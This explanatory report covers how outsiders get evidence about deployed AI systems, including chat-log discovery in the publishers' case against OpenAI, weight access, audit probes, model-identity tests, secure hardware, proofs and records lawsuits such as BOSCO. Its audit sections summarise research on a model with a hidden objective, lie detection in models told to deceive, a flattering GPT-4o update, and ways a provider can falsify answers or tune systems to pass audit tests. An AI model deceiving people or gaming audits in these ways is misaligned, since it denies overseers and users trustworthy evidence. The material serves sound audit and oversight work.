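Step 4 is easy to neglect. If 150 of 3,000 records are missing and the rest show no failures, the bound of about 1 in 1,000 applies only to the 2,850 remaining records, and all 150 missing ones could be failures.

In the publishers' lawsuit, the two sides used a similar method on nearly 20 million conversations, which the publishers selected from a list of metadata that OpenAI had given them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI then replaced more than a million of them that it had since deleted, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error".

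OpenAI pointed out that the publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations related to their content. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in 20 million, so a sample of 3,000 would have been useless to them. The replaced conversations also outnumbered the relevant ones by more than a thousand to one, so even a slight difference between the deleted conversations and their replacements could distort the result.

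### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The people whose words appear in a log usually have no part in the dispute over it. OpenAI described users who ask ChatGPT about their immigration status or draft intimate letters to a partner, none of whom could object in court.

The publishers first asked for conversations related to their articles in May 2024. A year later they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides then disagreed about what OpenAI had offered. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches, while the publishers wanted the whole sample.

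Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she considered sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and issuing a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material. She also found that conversations unrelated to the publishers were relevant, because OpenAI's defense depends partly on what else people use ChatGPT for.

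OpenAI's strongest objection was to the second safeguard, its software for removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI argued that a conversation about someone's finances or health is still private after those details are removed. Removing names also doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one user from her searches. OpenAI also complained that the court had protected the *Times*'s own chat logs from disclosure. It argued in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

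District Judge Sidney Stein rejected these objections on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

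By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing that January, according to the transcript News Plaintiffs cite. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later, 20 months after the first request. The publishers say this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made their articles harder to find.

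In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The publishers allege that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, and that it told the court it had no tools for searching such data when it did. Whatever the court decides about these allegations, a requester should ask which datasets and search tools the holder has already built for its own use.

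OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order and gave access under tight controls on copying and printing. It opposed the publishers' motion for penalties in August and accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In early November, the court had still not decided the central question of whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to use the articles (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

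### Asking for logs without exposing people

Few requesters can afford to litigate like this. The *Times* has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). But most requesters need far fewer records, and they can offer terms that a court never had to consider. For example, a reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, read 3,000 conversations on the holder's premises, and take away only the scores.

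Removing names can destroy the evidence in a fairness audit, since the system may have reacted to the name itself. The holder can replace each name with another that suggests the same sex and ethnic background, or label each record with the person's group before deleting the name. The requester should agree on the method with the holder and test it on a few dozen records before the holder applies it to the full set.

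OpenAI's rejected proposal would have used classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to describe most of the sample without showing anyone the text. This approach may suit other requesters better than it suited the publishers. A union, for example, could accept the classifier's counts if its reviewer is allowed to check them against a few hundred randomly chosen conversations.

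Some products keep no inputs or outputs that an outside party could request. Under "zero data retention", which a teachers' union standard asks for, the company deletes both once the system has answered. This protects users well, but nobody can check later what the system told them.

A deployer can reconcile the two by logging conversations for a limited period and telling users about it. If an assistant has 1,000 conversations a week, three weeks of logging would produce 3,000 records, but they would cover only those three weeks. Logging a random tenth of conversations would take 30 weeks to produce as many records, and would leave nine out of ten conversations unrecorded.

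## Weights, model internals and proof of which model is running

Logs record only what people happened to ask. Someone who has the weights can ask the model anything, as often as their own computers allow, without the developer seeing the questions or limiting their number. They can also observe the model's internal activity while it answers, and they can retrain it to test, for instance, whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse.

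The weights leave out much of the deployed system, though, including the system prompt, filters, tools and local data. If a requester ran the model behind a city's housing-aid assistant without the city's web pages, a wrong answer about income limits would not show whether the assistant makes the same mistake. Weights are more useful when the system is little more than the model, as with many scoring tools. For example, journalists who obtained the model file of a welfare-fraud tool in Rotterdam could run it on cases they chose.

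Some requesters don't need permission to get a model's weights, because the developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, let anyone download them. A city should therefore ask its vendor which model the product uses before arguing about access.

### Why developers refuse

Developers of closed models fear that any extra copy of the weights could be stolen or misused. A competitor could build on the model without paying for the research, and anyone with a copy could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The weights could also reveal personal information, because models memorize parts of their training data.

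There is evidence for these fears. API access alone is enough to extract training text, copy a model's abilities into another model, work out some of its technical features and bypass its safeguards, as Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Several major providers removed or restricted one API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). US federal purchasing guidance advises agencies against demanding weights.

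Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits but accept that many details should stay confidential. They suggest that a few members of an auditing team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a nondisclosure agreement.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access in a 2024 paper titled "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits". Later experiments gave them some support. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, and the team limited to the API did not, though it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the weights rather than the data. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors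 without it.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of access with that of queries and computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work, and varied its access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and its size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

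The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average results. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and deliberately made some fairer than others. They tested the probe on classifiers that were not used to train it. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3. An auditor with enough outputs can calculate the gap from them without looking inside the model. A union that wants to know whether a hiring tool favors men should therefore bargain for more test cases before weights.

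That advice assumes that the answers are genuine. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the answer flipped between yes and no while the model appeared about equally confident. The probe had to distinguish the falsified responses from the honest ones.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the same area under the curve that the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks falsified responses as more suspicious than honest ones scores 1.

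When the probe received only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it used. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting AUROC of about 0.69 is clearly better than chance, but an auditor relying on it would still make many false accusations. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it carries traces of the input that the model actually processed.

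Godinot and colleagues calculated that changing just two answers out of 400 can be enough to pass a fairness test. An auditor without access to internals may be able to prevent this by submitting test cases through ordinary accounts, so that the company doesn't know which answers to falsify.

The third task used four real language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe ran on transcripts in which someone asked a model whether a statement was true. In some, the system prompt told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without it.

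The probe reached a higher average AUROC with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, whose lies were already easier to spot from the text.

A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 (1 is perfect) might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, about 98% of its alarms will be false.

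The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, the model was under pressure to choose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than chance. More training data usually lowered the scores on new kinds of lie slightly, perhaps because the probes became too specialized. An auditor who trains a detector on staged lies can't assume that it will detect a vendor's chatbot misleading customers.

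These numbers are not targets for a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each, and the data were synthetic. The third task used large models but took its transcripts from a benchmark. The experiments gave no access beyond the hidden layers, so they did not test how much an auditor would gain from retraining a model or seeing its training data. The suggestion that auditors and companies negotiate over access, queries and computing power together probably still applies to real audits, because an auditor can sometimes make up for a lack of one with more of another.

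### Version labels and change notices

An auditor's findings about a model apply to a deployed system only if the system runs that model. Even an update that isn't meant to deceive anyone can change which model is running. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still held.

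A dated version name is better, but Facchini found a different pattern of bias behind the same dated name a year later. OpenAI has also returned a more specific code with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes in the spring of 2026 by sending the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six model names over two months. One dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4% of its answers. The steadiest of the six names returned 37 codes.

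Many of these codes may reflect only a different group of servers. But OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so an auditor can't tell a harmless change from an important one. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that it was sending requests for that name to that version.

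A requester can also ask for notice of changes, but providers don't always give details. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a particular model. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

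### Comparing a provider's answers with the real model's

An auditor who has the weights of the claimed model can compare the provider's answers with genuine ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out an early version of this test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect around ten answers to each from the genuine model and ten from the provider, with the same settings.
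2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word.
3. Add the average agreement among the genuine answers to the average agreement among the provider's answers. Subtract twice the average agreement between the two groups.
4. Mix the answers, divide them at random into two new groups, and repeat the calculation many times to see how often chance produces a result as large.

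Suppose two genuine answers agree at 12 positions on average, two of the provider's answers also agree at 12, but a genuine answer and a provider's answer agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both groups of answers came from the same model, the result would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a provider may have quantized the model (stored its weights less precisely to save memory) or made a mistake in the settings.

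Cai and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could easily defeat such a test. If the provider used a quantized substitute for only 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name was no more reliable, because a system prompt could usually make other companies' models say they were Llama.

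Honest providers can also be hard to verify, because they choose their own settings and rarely document them. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to various APIs and to their own copies of the models, with random word choice switched off, and the answers never matched exactly.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to allow for this honest variation. The test uses the genuine weights to calculate how unlikely the claimed model would be to write each of the provider's answers. It then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, such as a different randomness setting, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. Too many of these suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

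With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered a tenth of the requests, the test flagged the endpoint at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. Gao and colleagues' test caught none of these substitutions after TokenRhythm recalibrated it to tolerate the same honest variation. But in one trial, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform.

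Outside auditors can't do this for Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights, but they can check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With random word choice switched off, most prompts give the same first token every time, but a tied prompt gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other because of tiny irregularities in the calculation. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

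The auditor finds about five tied prompts and records 50 answers to each as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. In laboratory tests, the method detected models altered by a single step of further training with an AUROC of 0.87. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

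An alarm does not show what changed or whether the change matters. The method also cannot show that the auditor recorded the baseline from the right model. It needs an API that lets the user switch off randomness, which a resident using a city's chat window does not have, so the vendor or the city would have to run the test. A provider that knows the test prompts can tune its system to pass, and Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of prompts can catch a provider that has done so.

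The clearest evidence of deliberate substitution comes from tests of unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's style is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. A requester can guard against such resellers by asking the vendor whose account it uses to reach the model and requesting a recent invoice from the developer or an authorized cloud company.

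### Secure hardware

If the provider cooperates, hardware can identify the model without any test prompts. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects a calculation even from the computer's operator. It can vouch for a model in four steps, a process known as attestation:

1. The auditor and the developer record a hash of the audited weights and software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the original.
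2. The provider loads the model into the sealed-off area, and the hardware calculates the hash of whatever it has received.
3. The hardware signs a report containing that hash, using a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The requester checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The requester never receives the weights, so a developer can't object that they might leak. But the requester has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the method offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation process.

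Another limit, which matters more for a chatbot, is that the report covers only what the provider loaded into the sealed-off area. If the system prompt and filters sit outside it, the vendor can change them without changing the hash.

Some smaller companies, including Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud, already sell this service, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and Microsoft's Azure has a preview version. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of Google, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI, found that none of them offered it through their APIs. It estimates that vendors could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it, because the hardware already exists.

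Attestation identifies a model but does not show that it behaves well. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety tests inside secure hardware, so that the signed result also identifies the exact model tested. The prototype was slow and expensive, and could handle only a quantized model. A version on suitable graphics processors (GPUs) might still have about fivefold overhead, which would be tolerable for an occasional audit.

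### Proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a code that commits it to particular weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. This takes a lot of computing. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A provider could do this for a few disputed decisions, but not for every reply from a chatbot.

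Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, address a different problem, the cost of checking a claimed error rate. Suppose a vendor claims that its assistant gets 5% of questions wrong. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of it, and to reject the claim if it is off by more than 3 points. In between, either result will do. The gap *g* is the difference between the two tolerances:

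*g* = 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02

An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, or 2,500 when the gap *g* is 0.02. If the vendor helps, it runs the 2,500 evaluations and the auditor repeats on the order of 1/*g* of them, or 50. Halving the gap to 0.01 raises the vendor's share to 10,000 but the auditor's to only 100.

The simplest version relies on spot checks. The auditor fixes a set of 2,500 questions, and the vendor marks every answer right or wrong and hands over all the marks. The auditor confirms that the share marked wrong is within one percentage point of the claimed 5%, then evaluates a random sample of the answers itself. If the true error rate is above 8%, the vendor must have falsified at least about 2% of the marks to pass the first check, so each answer the auditor evaluates has about a 2% chance of exposing a false mark.

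"On the order of" leaves out a constant factor. Fifty checks would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing every false mark, and it takes about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even so, at two minutes per answer, doing 150 checks cuts the auditor's work from 83 hours to 5.

The scheme assumes that the vendor fixes the model before the audit and cannot change it after seeing the questions. It also assumes that the auditor can question that same model. The scheme can therefore confirm an error rate, but it can't show that the audited model is the one residents use. To show that, the auditor would still need attestation or one of the tests for changes.

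How much work the auditor saves also depends on where the questions come from. If they come from real residents, the auditor still has to collect all 2,500, and only the marking takes less work. If a public program generates them, the auditor needs far fewer. The vendor can then do its share once for any number of auditors, provided the program generates the questions from something unpredictable, such as a lottery draw held after the vendor has fixed the model. But the generated questions may not resemble what residents ask.

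Disagreement over marking is probably the biggest practical obstacle. The usable gap shrinks by twice the average disagreement between the auditor and the vendor. If they disagree about one answer in 100, a gap of 0.02 shrinks to zero and the guarantee disappears. They can agree on a marking key in advance for a question about an income limit, but they would have to accept a much wider gap for a question such as whether an answer was helpful.

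### What a requester can use today

| Method | Cost | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved version label | Almost nothing | Yes, if the vendor's software stores it |
| Comparison with the genuine weights | For 200 requests with *API-TAIL*, under $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a GPU | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Detection of changes | For hourly checks, Chauvin and colleagues estimate $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, and $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices | Yes, for roughly three quarters of the endpoints they tried |
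| Secure hardware | Under 3% of a busy server's output in Cai and colleagues' test of a small model | From some providers, but not the largest developers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing per answer | Not for routine use |
| Interactive proof | In the example, about 150 evaluations for the auditor and 2,500 for the vendor | As simple spot checks, if the vendor cooperates |

Detecting changes is cheap enough that a vendor can hardly refuse because of the cost. The auditor should have the vendor record a baseline on the day of the audit, continue the checks afterward, and report any alarm. An alarm would be a reason to repeat the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. These checks cover only the underlying model, so the vendor should also keep dated copies of the system prompt, the filter settings and the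 documents the assistant searches.

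## Public-records requests and the lawsuits over them

A vendor can refuse to record a baseline or hand over its settings, but under freedom-of-information laws a public body that uses the vendor's product must release the documents it holds or give a legal reason for withholding them. Requesters can use these laws to learn about a vendor's AI system only from records that a public body made or received.

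### How a request proceeds

The details differ between countries and between American states, but most requests follow a similar course:

1. The public body looks for the records. It has to release what exists but usually doesn't have to create anything. If nobody at city hall ever measured how often a chatbot is wrong, a request for its error rate will produce nothing.
2. If a company supplied the records, the body may ask whether the company objects. US federal agencies have had to do this since 1987 for records that a company marked as confidential.
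3. The body releases the records, blacks out parts of them, or refuses. US federal agencies have 20 working days to decide and often miss the deadline.
4. The requester can appeal to a more senior official or to an independent body, such as Spain's Council of Transparency and Good Governance.
5. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue. In a US federal case, the agency then has to justify to a judge whatever it withheld.

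A company whose objection fails at step 2 can also go to court. *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets to block public* (Spivack, 2026) describes a dispute over buses in Los Angeles. The manufacturer New Flyer had promised more than 50 full-time jobs, at $11 to nearly $50 an hour, under a $500 million contract. Jobs to Move America, a labor-oriented nonprofit, asked the transit authority for records showing whether New Flyer had kept its promise. The authority planned to release them, but New Flyer sued and the authority did not contest the suit. Jobs to Move America spent more than 18 months in court before it got many of the documents. They showed that New Flyer had paid many workers no more than $17 an hour early in the contract. The company later settled a fraud complaint for $7 million without admitting wrongdoing.

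Public bodies tend to refuse on a few familiar grounds, and a requester can sometimes avoid a refusal by narrowing the request.

| Ground for refusal | Example | What the requester can try |
|---|---|---|
| "We have no such record" | Draft One discarded the first drafts of police reports | Ask for records the body almost certainly has, such as the contract, invoices and settings |
| Trade secrets or confidential business information | A New York judge let much of Kawasaki's contract data stay secret | Ask for the body's own audits, and for a copy with only the secret parts blacked out |
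| Security | Spain's government argued that source code would help hackers | Leave out passwords and network details, and offer to keep the material confidential |
| Personal data | Residents' messages to a city chatbot | Ask for a random sample with identifying details removed |
| Internal deliberation | The US housing department withheld AI prompts and responses | Ask for the factual parts, and for any AI text that went into the final document |

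In Britain, a public body can now combine some of these grounds. Many British exemptions apply only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Narrows the Route To FOI Disclosure* (2025) explains a ruling on a journalist's 2017 request for information about trade talks, in which the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that a body relying on several such exemptions can add up the interests in secrecy. Two grounds that are each too weak alone could therefore succeed together. The court expected few cases to be that finely balanced, but a request for a vendor's security tests could be one of them, since it raises both commercial and security concerns.

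### Argus Leader and confidential business information

In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps per year. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts, citing Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

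At the time, most federal courts treated such information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. After a trial, a district court found that the information the newspaper had requested didn't meet that standard, and the department didn't appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, continued the case and won in the US Supreme Court in 2019 (*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

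The Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm and held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have required the government to show some genuine harm to the owner's business.

Labeling information "confidential" doesn't prove that a company keeps it private, so Spivack overstates the ruling in writing that companies can now compel the government to keep information secret just by applying that label. A vendor that shows its accuracy figures to every potential customer without a confidentiality agreement would have a weaker claim to secrecy than one that shows them to nobody.

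Exemption 4 still has limits. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold a record only if it can reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The information must also be commercial. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their workers were not commercial.

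An AI vendor can usually meet the *Argus Leader* test for confidentiality when the records are its system prompts and internal test results, because it rarely shows them to anyone. The government has more control over whether it assures the vendor of privacy, and an agency can settle that in advance with a disclosure clause in the purchase contract.

### Kawasaki's subway cars

*Argus Leader* applies only to the federal law, but every state has some form of trade-secret exemption. A case about subway cars shows what a state's exemption can cover. Kawasaki has a contract worth more than $4 billion to build up to 1,612 cars for New York's transit agency, and its bid promised to spend $270 million on high-quality American jobs. The contract requires Kawasaki to report on jobs and suppliers so that the agency can check whether the company is complying.

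Jobs to Move America asked for those reports and for records of the agency's own monitoring. The agency refused in 2023, citing trade secrets among other reasons, and the case reached oral argument in July 2024. Justice Judy Kim ruled on October 23, 2026. Spivack (2026) reports in *The public isn't entitled to a government contractor's data about contract compliance* that she let much of the compliance information stay secret. She had not yet decided whether the public could see the agency's audits of the contract.

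A Kawasaki executive had told the court that the data would help competitors work out the company's costs, and that the number and staffing of its workstations would reveal how it assembles the train cars. An AI vendor could make almost the same argument about a monthly report on its chatbot's errors, because the report might reveal which topics the chatbot handles badly and how many people the vendor employs to correct it. One trial court's ruling about trains doesn't decide whether that argument would succeed, but it suggests that a city can require a vendor to report on performance and still be unable or unwilling to show residents the reports. The vendor would have a harder time claiming that a city employee's test of the chatbot is a trade secret.

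### The BOSCO case

BOSCO is a program that decides whether a Spanish household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program checks them against the legal requirements and returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. Rejected applicants usually get no explanation.

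Far fewer households received the discount than the 2.5 million the previous government had estimated. Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that investigates public institutions, counted 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). FSFE, a group that campaigns for open software, gives figures of about 1.5 million out of 4.5 million in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. The software may have been one cause, but Civio also blamed a complicated application process.

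Rejected applicants told Civio about decisions that looked wrong. One applicant, a retired widow, had applied on the basis of her income. She qualified as a pensioner even if her income was above the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy to release BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that explained how it worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code.

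Even without the code, the documents helped Civio show that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. However, a specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build, and the program may do something else. An outsider might have found more errors by entering invented households and comparing the results with the regulations. But only electricity companies could enter cases, so Civio went to court for the code.

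A central administrative court in Madrid dismissed Civio's case in a judgment dated December 30, 2021, which Civio calls the 2022 ruling. The National Court rejected Civio's appeal in April 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* reports that it had to pay €2,000 in costs for the first defeat and €1,500 for the second.

Both courts accepted that copyright protected the code, although the state had written the program. They also accepted a security report by the official in charge of the ministry's computer systems. The official warned that attackers could study the code to find an unknown flaw, then use it to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or read sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. Civio replied that the code shouldn't contain passwords for the connected databases, and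 pointed out that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

The National Court added that BOSCO was merely a tool and that judges could still review the legality of each decision. That does little to help an applicant who sees only a red flag and cannot tell which condition the program marked as unmet.

By then the Council of Transparency had changed its position on access to algorithms, and it withdrew from the case. Spain's Supreme Court heard the appeal in July 2025 and ruled for Civio on September 11 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*.

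The court agreed that the code was copyrighted but held that an exemption never blocks access automatically. The public body must show a specific harm and weigh it against the interest in disclosure. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The court gave this purpose less weight because the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, largely outside the market. It also said the government could reduce any remaining risk by making Civio promise not to distribute the code or use it for other purposes.

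On security, the court could not reopen the finding that disclosure would increase the risk of an attack, but it could decide whether that risk justified a refusal. The government's cryptology center had said that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The court reasoned that if such a general risk were enough, nobody could obtain a public body's source code. Outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early enough to fix them, and the code contained no applicants' data.

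The Tribunal Supremo weighed these risks against the importance of the discount to poor households, the lack of reasons for rejections, and the absence of an independent authority that checks such programs. An automated error also recurs in every similar case. The court concluded that only the code would show precisely whether BOSCO followed the law, so a description of how the program worked was not enough. It ordered the government to give Civio the code.

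The government had not complied with the ruling by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which made enforcing it a goal for 2026. A timeline of the case in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* listed no delivery as of August 2026. Such delays are common in Spain, even after a requester wins. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025 that public bodies had not obeyed, 324 of them in central government.

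### What BOSCO means for other systems

The ruling is strong precedent for a rule-based program that a Spanish public body wrote itself. It is weaker precedent for a product that a city buys. The court's argument about copyright would apply less strongly to a private vendor, which has an investment to recover and competitors to worry about, but the city would still have to weigh the competing interests.

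The code would also reveal less about a modern AI system. BOSCO's code contains the rules that decide each application, so a programmer can compare it line by line with the regulations. A city chatbot's code may do little more than send a resident's question to a language model and display the reply.

Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, accepts much of this. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2026), he argues that the ruling's principles apply to machine-learning systems too, and that public bodies shouldn't use systems they can't explain to decide people's rights. But he considers source code neither the only nor the best form of transparency, because most citizens can't understand it and a duty to publish it might put off qualified suppliers. He says public bodies must find other ways to be transparent where access to the code is not feasible.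 He thinks Spain's AI supervision agency could check public-sector algorithms.

### Other attempts to obtain algorithms

The American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman had tried to get similar material on a larger scale. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) describes their 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including tools for bail, policing and child welfare. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave them both an algorithm and details of its development.

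Brauneis and Goodman found two obstacles besides vendors' claims of trade secrecy. Many agencies had never created the records that would explain how a program worked, or had not insisted that the vendor supply them. Their results describe small statistical models that predate chatbots, but both obstacles could just as easily arise when a city buys access to a language model today.

Journalists had more success in Rotterdam, which until 2021 had used a machine-learning model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients might be committing fraud. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested details of the model under Dutch records law. Rotterdam released the code, the list of variables and, when a lawsuit looked possible, the model file. The journalists also obtained training data covering 12,707 people.

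They could then change one fact about a person, keep the rest the same, and see how the score changed. In findings published with *Wired* and Dutch partners in March 2023, they reported that being female, young or a parent, or speaking poor Dutch, could raise a person's score. A requester with only the city's description of the model could not have measured these effects.

Allegheny County owned its tool, Rotterdam held its model, and Spain had written BOSCO itself, so all three could release the material without relying on an outside developer. Even under those conditions, requesters don't always get the code. FSFE describes a Dutch volunteer who asked for the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates, and lost in court. In France, a 2016 law treats source code as an administrative document that public bodies must release in certain circumstances, but courts have blocked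 access in some cases.

| Request | What the requester wanted | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain | Specification, test results and source code | Documents in 2019; court order for the code, not delivered by the end of 2025 | Seven years to the order |
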